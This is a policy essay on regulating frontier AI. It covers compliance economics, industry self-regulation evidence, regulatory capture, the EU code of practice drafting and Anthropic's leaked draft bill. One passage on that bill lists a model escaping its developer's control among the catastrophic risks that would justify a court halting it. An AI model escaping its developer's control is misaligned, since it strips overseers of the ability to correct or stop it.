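The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a dedicated regulator in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator would be able to compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release, and intervene when it identified harm. The institute praised AISI's technical capacity but objected that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation and is disconnected from regulatory action. If AISI finds a dangerous flaw, no regulator is ready to stop the release. The institute had called for statutory powers in *Safety first?*, before the Seoul AI summit of 2024.

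In November the Commons committee went further, proposing a regulator, separate from AISI, that could also pause high-risk training and suspend services already in use. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* gives a reason for the separation: turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Separation solves only part of this problem, because developers may still volunteer less about their models, even to testers they like, if AISI's findings can lead to a ban. If testing were compulsory, the regulator would be sure of having a model to test, but would have to rely on penalties and whistleblowers to learn what the developer already knew about it.

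Britain also has limited reach. The committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. A British regulator could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer might delay its British launch instead, and people using the model elsewhere could still attack Britain. As of late November the government had not committed to such a regulator. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the prime minister proposed independent assessment and incident reporting as part of an international agreement, to be concluded in November 2027.

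### Can regulators know enough, and keep up?

AISI is the best British evidence that a government can understand AI if it spends enough. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, and with attracting leading technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay. It is less certain that an enforcement agency could recruit as well, because people who accept lower pay to study the newest models may not accept it for enforcement work.

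A single AI regulator might also know too little about hospitals or law firms. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, make this objection to a parliamentary proposal for one statutory body covering every sector, and the existing regulators would prefer better coordination instead. The objection is weaker against a regulator for the most capable models, because few developers build them and some dangers arise before any hospital or law firm uses them.

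Uniform principles are less likely to freeze practice than detailed rules are. The FSA could punish a trading strategy nobody had imagined, and the ICO has applied a data law written before modern chatbots to the companies that make them. The Tony Blair Institute would leave thresholds and test methods to authorities that can revise them without new primary legislation. If a principle blocks a useful experiment, a regulator can grant a limited exception. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* (2026) describes an ICO plan to give innovators "time-limited flexibility" from parts of data protection law, so a public body would still decide when they could depart from the statute.

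Flexible principles can, however, take companies by surprise. British firms mis-sold personal pensions for years before regulators acted. The FSA's predecessor then used broad duties, such as the duty to recommend suitable products, to make the firms review their past sales, and critics accused it of changing the law retrospectively. An AI regulator could avoid some of this criticism by giving notice before a stricter reading of "necessary" takes effect, but developers could use the notice period to collect as much data as possible.

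## When organisations obey rules they wrote themselves

Whoever writes a rule, the company it binds still has to decide whether to obey it. Economists usually model that decision as a comparison of costs. A company complies when

*S* < *p* × *F* + *R*

Here *S* is the money the company would save by breaking the rule, *p* is the probability that somebody detects the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *R* is the reputational loss the company expects.

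Suppose a company would save £10 million by breaking a rule, the fine is £50 million, and the company has no reputation to lose. If the regulator detects 5% of breaches, the expected fine is £2.5 million and the company breaks the rule. At 25% detection, the expected fine rises to £12.5 million and the company complies. The threshold is 20%, where the expected fine equals the saving. Reputation can make up for weak inspection, because even at 5% detection the company would comply if it expected a breach to cost it more than £7.5 million in lost business.

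Real managers are less calculating than this. Some obey the law because it is the law, and others break it because nobody told their staff about it. The condition is still useful for working out what happens when a company controls the rule as well as its own conduct.

### Three clean records

Three hypothetical firms would each have to spend £10 million a year to meet a statutory standard in full, but the law lets them write their own codes. One sets its code at 100% of the statutory standard, another at 70% and the third at 40%, so complying costs them £10 million, £7 million and £4 million a year respectively. The regulator fines a firm £50 million for any breach of its own code.

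| Level of the firm's code | Yearly cost of obeying it | If the regulator detects 25% of breaches | If the regulator detects 10% of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £10 million | Obeys | Breaks its code |
| 70% | £7 million | Obeys | Breaks its code |
| 40% | £4 million | Obeys | Obeys |

At 25% detection, every firm complies with its own code but only one is in conformity, the same result as for the three chatbot companies with different retention limits. At 10% detection, the expected fine is £5 million, and only the firm with the weakest code has a clean record. It is also the only firm still spending money on protection, which is the strongest argument for loose codes under a weak regulator.

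A higher fine would make the other two firms obey their codes again, but it would not raise the standards those codes set. The strict firm could save £6 million a year by rewriting its code at 40%, and no inspector could fine it for that. The regulator would have to reject weak codes, as in Braithwaite's scheme of enforced self-regulation, or enforce the statutory standard directly. If the £50 million fine applied to anything below 100% and the regulator detected 25% of breaches, the expected fine would be £12.5 million, so no firm would gain by falling short to save £6 million.

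### How an industry body decides how hard to look

An industry body can inspect and punish its members, so it might seem a better enforcer than a single firm. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models what such a body would do if it cared only about its members' welfare.

A customer gives a broker money to invest, and only the broker can see whether the investment did well. He can falsely report a bad result and pocket the difference. The customer can discourage this by relying on investigations, with a penalty for brokers who lie, or by paying a success fee so generous that lying isn't worth the risk. The more investigation there is, the smaller the fee can be.

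The industry body chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, put numbers on the model, and these make its logic easier to follow. A good investment returns 200 and a bad one returns 20, so a broker who lies about a good one gains 180. If an investigator catches him, he keeps none of it. Brokers also dislike risk: the value they put on money rises with its square root. If the body investigates a share *p* of the bad results that brokers report, the smallest fee that keeps a broker honest is

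(1 − *p*)² × 180

If the body never investigates, the customer must pay the full 180. The fee falls to about 83 if it investigates 32% of bad reports, and to about 20 if it investigates 67%.

Brokers therefore gain from lax enforcement even if none of them cheats. They gain only up to a point, because high fees drive away customers who can invest elsewhere. On these figures, about 15% of potential customers would invest if nobody investigated, 37% if the body investigated 32% of bad reports, and 50% if it investigated 67%. Brokers do best when 32% of bad reports are investigated, but a government acting for customers would choose 67%, even though each of its investigations costs four times as much as the industry's.

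*The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000) presents an earlier version of the same economists' model. In it, the body also sets lower penalties than customers want, and it might investigate less when investigations become cheaper. This weakens the argument for self-regulation that industry can inspect more cheaply than government, because a body that represents its members may not want to use that advantage.

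Suppose the government can see how often the industry body investigates and can add its own investigations. Customers pay for any the government adds, so some customers leave and the brokers lose business.

| Industry body investigates | Brokers' payoff if the government stays out | Government's best reply | Brokers' payoff after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate a further 32% | 10 |
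| 67% | 11 | Stay out | 11 |

If the industry body could ignore the government, it would choose an enforcement level of 32% and earn its members 17. When it has to account for the government's response, its best choice is 67%, by a narrow margin. The government then has no reason to investigate anyone, and customers get the same level of enforcement the government would have provided, at the industry's lower cost.

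### Testing the threat

Van Koten and Ortmann tested this prediction on 168 participants in a Prague laboratory in 2011. Half played the industry body and half the government, though the instructions used neutral labels. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired every industry player with a government player. The industry player chose an investigation rate, the government player saw it and responded, and both earned money according to a payoff table like the one above. Other versions changed the chance of a good investment, offered six rates instead of three, or showed the payoffs as a branching tree.

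In the early rounds, fewer than half of the pairs typically reached the predicted outcome. By the last few rounds, 50–60% did, compared with the 11% that random choices would produce. The industry players, who had to anticipate the government's reply, made most of the mistakes. In the last two rounds, more than 90% of the government players chose their best reply.

This moderately supports the theory. In the version with a higher chance of a good investment, success meant that both sides investigated at the low rate, because the game offered so few options. We can therefore learn little from that version about whether a threat can make government investigation unnecessary. The participants also knew exactly what the government would gain from each reply, whereas firms in a real industry have to guess whether ministers will have the money and the resolve to act.

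The theory also assumes that the industry body does what it announces. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, dropped this assumption. If the body promises to investigate 67% of bad reports and the government believes it, the body can quietly cut its rate to 32% and raise its member brokers' payoff from 11 to 17. The government expects this, so it investigates 67% of bad reports whatever the body promises. The body's best reply is then to investigate nobody, because extra checks would only drive away more customers. Brokers end up with a payoff of 8 instead of 11, and customers with 6 instead of 13.

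In an experiment with 216 participants, government and industry players chose at the same time. In the last few rounds, 75–85% of pairs settled on the predicted outcome, in which only the government player investigated.

In 2018, van Koten proposed a fairly light remedy in which the government would check that the industry body carries out the investigations it has announced, and punish it if it does not. The published version, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021), concludes that the government may have to oversee both the body and its members. An AI developer that promises safety tests before each release presents the same difficulty, because outsiders can read the promise months before they can find out whether the developer kept it.

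An industry's own investigations can also make reputation a weaker deterrent. Without them, customers may drop a broker who reports too many bad results, even if nobody can prove fraud. In DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), investigations can replace this punishment, which leaves brokers better off and customers worse off.

### Escalating sanctions

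*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes that regulators begin with persuasion and turn to punishment only if it fails. Threatening every firm wastes effort on those that would have complied anyway and may turn them hostile, but a regulator that only persuades will soon meet firms that listen and change nothing. If a firm doesn't put things right, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. It eases off when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom.

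They drew a similar pyramid for whole industries, which can lose the right to write their own codes. An industry starts with self-regulation, moves to enforced self-regulation if it abuses that freedom, and ends up under direct rules with punishment for breaches.

The sanction at the top of the pyramid must be severe enough that no firm would choose to hold out until the end. It must also be able to stop a firm that fines don't deter because it is reckless or incompetent. But even a severe sanction deters little if firms doubt the regulator will use it. If the company that saves £10 million by breaking a rule would lose £500 million with its licence, but sees only a 1% chance of the regulator going that far, its expected loss is £5 million. That is less than it saves, so it holds out. A £50 million fine that the regulator imposes half the time creates an expected loss of £25 million. A regulator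 that can only send a warning letter or close a firm down may therefore have less influence than one with several penalties it is willing to use.

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is low by this standard, at $1 million per violation. A developer that saved $10 million through a single violation would profit even if the state were certain to catch it. However, prosecutors could try to prove several violations, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. British MPs have proposed a regulator with much stronger sanctions, with powers to pause high-risk training and suspend services. It would still need to know when a developer had failed to correct a problem, since it would have no reason to escalate if it thought persuasion had worked.

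### A chemical industry code without penalties

The American chemical industry provides something close to a natural test of self-regulation without escalating penalties. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public reputation. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. For more than a decade the programme had no independent certification and no penalties for members that performed badly.

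Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three ways such a programme can fail. The firms with the worst records may be the most eager to join, because they gain most from the association's good name. Firms may make less effort after joining. And because the whole industry shares the damage when a plant leaks, each firm may leave expensive improvements to the others. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already found collective-action problems of this kind in Responsible Care.

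King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested two predictions about the programme. The first was that peer pressure and shared norms would spread good practice among members, and the second was that firms would claim membership without doing the work. Their results favoured the second, and they concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that members had improved more slowly than the industry as a whole. The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme, which outsiders would verify. These changes may well have been an improvement, but they came after the period King and Lenox had studied.

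Comparing members with other firms can mislead, because the firms that joined may have differed from the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much a given plant pollutes. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants outside the programme.

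Membership did improve performance on accidents, according to a study of 2,963 plants over the same years, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). As an instrument for membership, the study used the pressure that regulators put on firms over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but had no obvious direct effect on accidents at a particular plant.

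The most likely explanation is who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people downwind. Braithwaite expected this pattern in voluntary programmes. An AI developer would likewise have good commercial reasons to write and follow strict rules on outages or leaked customer data, but weaker reasons to spend heavily on risks to strangers.

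Responsible Care later moved away from pure self-policing. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that from 2005 the programme required every member to obtain independent certification.

### What firms confess

Regulators cannot check everything themselves. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for possible leaks, which produced at least four million readings. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore introduced a policy in 1995 that rewards firms for auditing themselves and reporting the violations they find.

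The EPA divides a fine into a part that recovers what the firm gained from the violation and a punitive part, which the agency calls "gravity". It waives the whole punitive part if the firm finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60, among other conditions. The firm must still pay back its gain. By May 2000 the EPA was reporting that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

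Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999 with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations, against 17% of the others. The average fine, before any discount for self-reporting, was $5,674 per self-reported violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one case that the EPA publicised, the telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

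The structure of the discount may explain much of this. A firm that cares only about money should confess when the punitive share of its fine is larger than its chance of escaping detection. GTE's fine was 98% punitive, so it gained by confessing if it saw more than a 2% chance that the EPA would find out. If a factory had saved a lot of money by not installing a filter, and only 30% of its fine would be punitive, it would confess only if it put the chance of detection above 70%. The policy also excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm.

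There are less damning explanations. Paperwork errors are probably cheaper to find than leaks, and a firm that admits to illegal emissions may expose itself to private lawsuits. Some firms may have found and fixed serious problems without telling anyone, which would be good for the environment but would not appear in the EPA's files. But Pfaff and Sanchirico also raise the possibility that firms disclosed minor violations to distract the agency from major ones. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a regulator should not judge a self-reporting scheme by the number of reports it receives.

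### Which firms keep a promise to police themselves

Disclosures of minor violations could still be informative if the firms that made them were also reducing their pollution. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities that had used a federal self-disclosure programme and promised to police themselves. On average, these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among facilities with poor ones.

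The difference between clean and bad facilities matters more than the average. Regulators seem to have learned something true about a clean facility's future conduct from its promise, and they sensibly looked elsewhere. They learned little from a bad facility's promise and apparently did not relax their scrutiny. In the later version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that firms which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance, and argued that the lighter enforcement these firms received was justified.

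Rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections can, however, encourage deliberate violations. Stafford (2008) modelled firms that commit some violations by accident and others on purpose. In the model, the promise of leniency led firms to audit more and fix more accidental violations. Under plausible conditions, a firm could also use self-policing as a substitute for deliberate compliance, disclosing its accidental violations to earn fewer inspections and then using the reduced scrutiny to break other rules on purpose.

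In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied what makes firms keep their commitments to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and significantly less likely if they had poor compliance histories. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

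They also found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This need not contradict the brokers' model, in which threats make the industry behave. Heavy surveillance is also a kind of threat, and a firm that expects inspections may not need an explicit warning. The firms that received explicit threats may also have been ones that signed up only to placate the regulator, in which case the threats did not cause them to break their commitments. The finding fits quite well with Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with persuasion while keeping penalties in reserve. It offers less support for governments that hope to reform a bad company by threatening it into writing a code.

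### From factories to AI developers

Some of this evidence should apply to AI. A dozen developers, like several thousand factories, can save money by skipping precautions that mainly benefit other people. There is also no obvious reason to expect the developers' self-reports to be less selective than GTE's.

Free-riding may be less of a problem among AI developers because there are so few of them. Suppose a scandal would cost an industry £600 million, shared equally. Each of a dozen AI developers would lose £50 million, while each of the 1,759 firms in the pollution study would have lost about £340,000. If breaking a rule saves £10 million and has a 25% chance of causing the scandal, the developer expects to lose £12.5 million and complies, whereas the chemical firm expects to lose about £85,000 and breaks the rule. A small group can also monitor its members more easily, but it can agree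 on low standards more easily too, and a developer that expected to gain customers from a rival's scandal would have less reason to prevent one.

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the brokers' industry body could not be completely lax because customers would leave. Many of the people at risk from a catastrophic misuse of AI are not customers of AI developers, so they cannot apply this pressure. An industry body for AI developers might therefore enforce its catastrophe rules less strictly than the brokers' body in the model.

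A company also can't pay more in penalties than it owns, and the damage from a catastrophe could be many times that amount. This is a reason to penalise a skipped test or a false report before anything goes wrong, when the fine can still be larger than what the company saved by breaking the rule. Suspending a model that thousands of businesses rely on would hurt those businesses as well as the developer, so the threat is less credible than a threat to close one polluting plant.

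A factory's past record was the best predictor of whether it would keep its promises. Regulators had years of inspections and could compare thousands of sites. AI developers have only a short history under any safety statute, and under a law like SB 53 a clean record may only mean that the developer's framework demands little. A regulator could instead look at how a developer has behaved under data protection law, but a company that handles personal data well may not test carefully for weapons risks.

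With only a dozen developers to oversee, a regulator could inspect every one each year. But detection also depends on whether inspectors can recognise a breach, which America's meat inspectors often could not. If AI inspectors recognised one breach in twenty, the expected penalty from a £50 million fine would be £2.5 million, too little to deter a company from a breach that saves it £10 million.

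## Industry influence over codes and over regulators

An inspector who cannot recognise a breach has to ask someone who can, and in AI that person often works, or has worked, for a developer. Officials who approve codes need the same help. It is difficult to tell whether a company is informing officials or steering them.

### What counts as capture

Some definitions of regulatory capture cover nearly all lobbying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Under that definition, it would count as capture if a company got a regulator to correct an arithmetic mistake in a draft rule.

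Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for more evidence from anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must say what the public interest requires, and show that a rule or its enforcement moved away from it and towards the industry's interests. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift and did something that could have caused it. They call capture "strong" when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and "weak" when the regulation still does some good.

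Suppose a regulator plans to let chatbot companies store conversations for thirty days. One company shows that fraud investigations usually need forty-five, and the regulator confirms this with the police and extends the limit. The company has participated legitimately, even though it wanted the longer limit all along. If it had hidden its own finding that investigators rarely look at anything older than a week, the same change would be a small case of regulatory capture, though the text of the final rule would be identical.

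The stricter test will miss some capture, because companies rarely write down an intention to mislead, and officials who spend years among engineers may come to share their view of risk without anyone planning it. But without a test of this kind, a critic could call any rule that industry tolerates captured and conclude that regulation never works.

### How a few companies can outweigh millions of people

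George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why industries often get their way. Suppose a looser storage rule would save each of twelve AI developers £20 million a year and cost each of 60 million users £5 in lost privacy. Users would lose £300 million and developers would gain £240 million, so the change would do more harm than good. Yet each developer would spend millions to get it, while few users would think £5 worth an evening spent answering the consultation. Users could share the cost of a campaign, but each can leave that to the others.

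Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers used many trucks, and lower where trucks competed closely with the railways. He also expected industries to seek regulation that keeps out newcomers, so a large developer's support for strict licensing does not by itself show public spirit. His argument explains the GDPR less well. That law put large costs on a few rich companies for the benefit of a scattered public, so voters and campaigners evidently do take notice sometimes.

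Industry can also gain influence by controlling information. A company can withhold a test result, or it can overwhelm an agency with technical material that only well-funded groups can afford to read. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls the second tactic "information capture". *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all three. A third route to influence is the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. An official who hopes for a job with a developer may not want to annoy it.

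*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, was an early study of industry influence on AI policy, linked to the research organisation RAND. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reached the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The sample was small, and the interviews record what insiders suspected, not how often companies succeeded in influencing policy. They also took place before developers began publishing their own legislative programmes.

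### Openings for capture in each design

| Opening | Self-written codes | Statutory principle with an independent regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The company or its association | Legislators, whom industry lobbies; the regulator writes guidance after consulting companies |
| Who approves | Nobody, or an agency that relies heavily on the company's evidence | The legislature; courts can correct the regulator |
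| Who funds the monitor | Usually the company | Taxpayers, or companies through a compulsory levy |
| Who may leave for another scheme | A company can rewrite its code, and sometimes change its certifier | A company must relocate, leave the market or get the law changed |

Critics say that self-written codes merely make regulatory capture official. This is nearly true by definition under pure self-regulation, because the company openly writes rules that it would otherwise have to pressure a regulator to adopt. One advantage of this openness is that nobody mistakes the company's code for a public judgement, whereas a captured regulator's lenient guidance carries the state's authority. The criticism is weaker against approved codes such as Braithwaite's, where it depends on whether industry has captured the approving agency.

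Defenders of codes reply that an independent regulator gives industry a single target. If industry has a 20% chance of capturing the one regulator that oversees twelve developers, there is an 80% chance that all twelve face a proper standard. If each developer instead writes its own code, and each code independently has a 20% chance of being too weak, the same number of developers end up with weak rules on average, but the chance that all twelve codes are sound is only about 7%. For data retention this may be no worse, because the companies with good codes still protect their own users. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, one weak code may be enough to allow serious harm. Assuming equal odds also makes codes look better than they are, because a company can weaken its own code without persuading anyone else.

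Dividing the job among several regulators does not obviously help. State and federal supervisors take turns examining American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, and both apply the same rules. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that the federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. Part of the difference in leniency came from the states' greater concern for their local economies, and they found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. A regulator can therefore be too lenient without being captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and a local regulator may be more lenient than a national one.

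Companies can also bypass a regulator by lobbying to change the statute. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares industry's lobbying positions with the Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to data protection and AI law. Matching positions don't show who persuaded whom. Statutory principles are clearly open to industry influence, but changing them at least requires a public vote by legislators.

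### Who drafted the EU's code for AI developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how much companies can influence a text they do not write. The idea came from Italy, France and Germany, which in November 2023 opposed strict duties for the large models behind chatbots and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) argues that technology companies used privileged, often top-level access that year to keep stricter requirements out of the AI Act. The final Act contained binding duties as well as a code.

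The Commission's AI Office asked thirteen unpaid independent experts, most of them from institutions outside the EU, to draft the code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The experts did not need consensus and adopted some rules that many participants rejected.

Access was unequal, however. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups, while everyone else met the chairs mainly in four plenary sessions where few people could speak. The Act gives some support for this arrangement, since it provides for developers to "participate" in drawing up codes and for other groups only to "support the process". Developers also know the technology best and are the ones who must follow the rules. Their knowledge is a reason to question them, but the AI Office could have done so with campaigners present.

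Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). They also alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given special access to a few leading American companies.

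Comparing the published drafts shows what changed. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) compare all four versions in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* examines the third closely.

| Version | Which severe risks developers had to assess | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A single list of six | First rules on copyright |
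| December 2024 | A main list, plus "additional risks for consideration" | Text grows from 36 to 66 pages |
| March 2025 | Four compulsory risks; discrimination becomes optional | Concessions to developers on copyright |
| July 2025 | No ranking; developers must analyse whether other risks are severe enough to count | Protection for whistleblowers disappears; outside evaluation stays |

Civil-society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that the optional list would also limit outside evaluation, because evaluators would examine only the risks a developer had chosen to identify. On copyright, CEPIC objected on behalf of picture agencies in *From Bad to Worse* that the third draft had dropped a general requirement to train models only on lawfully accessed works.

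The third draft partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. If the public interest includes protection from discrimination, the draft moved away from it, and Meta's paper shows that at least one company was pushing for lighter rules. But this doesn't show that industry pressure caused the change. Some experts believed the code demanded more than the Act allowed, which would have been a proper reason to trim it. The final version reversed the ranking of risks that campaigners had attacked, but it also dropped the whistleblower protections.

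Torchio and Goodgeri conclude that the Commission mostly managed the process well and that the result was an "acceptable compromise", but that transparency declined from around the third draft. Industry was unhappy too. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause and that Meta had not signed. Complaints from both sides prove little, since each side would gain from complaining whatever the text contained. The chairs could explain why particular passages changed, but they signed confidentiality declarations that last until July 2030.

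Developers also had influence because a voluntary code that no large developer signed would have been a failure. The Commission had leverage too, since it could impose common rules if the code failed. The final text probably reflects both pressures. Whether it required less than the statute is a separate question. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records that a member of the European Parliament complained of possible discrepancies between the code and the statute.

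### Anthropic's draft bill

In the United States, the AI developer Anthropic has tried to draft AI legislation itself. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) opposed any federal override of state AI laws unless the federal law was strong enough to replace them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company also wanted evaluators with no financial ties to developers, and a system for assigning them that would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

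On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. It would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

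Under the draft bill described in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk before the model could be stopped. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and be as large as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The court could then halt the model for 45 days.

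Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that members of the House had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but did not mention the harm of leaving it in use. He also thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law, because it would stop states from suspending dangerous models.

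The draft also had merits. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also saw a reason to limit executive power for those who distrust the president holding it. Anthropic had such a reason, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Fear of an official's grudge may justify a role for judges, but it does little to explain why developers should choose their own evaluators or why the bill should override state laws.

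*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports the opposite objection from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who thought the bill would cover too many companies and harm start-ups. This is Stigler's worry about rules that burden newcomers, though the bill's $500 million revenue test may partly address it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating how developers shut models down. He accepted that it was probably time to review the thresholds borrowed from California. He defended requiring a court's approval but conceded that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. The blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its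 Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which reproduces his statement, answers that a government facing an irreversible danger should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards.

By 30 November Anthropic's position had moved further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act proposed letting more protective state laws remain in force.

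By Carpenter and Moss's test, Anthropic's bill was an attempt at influence that has not captured anything so far. Its weakest parts still show what to look for in a company's draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a proposal by OpenAI, which specified the override of state law far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the scheme depended.

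### Remedies, tested and untested

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*, the source of the pyramid of penalties, also proposes a defence against capture called *tripartism*. It gives a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to sit in on negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. If the regulator is too lenient with a company, the group can act in its place. The group might itself be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for its position. It might also be too eager to punish, and damage cooperation that was working.

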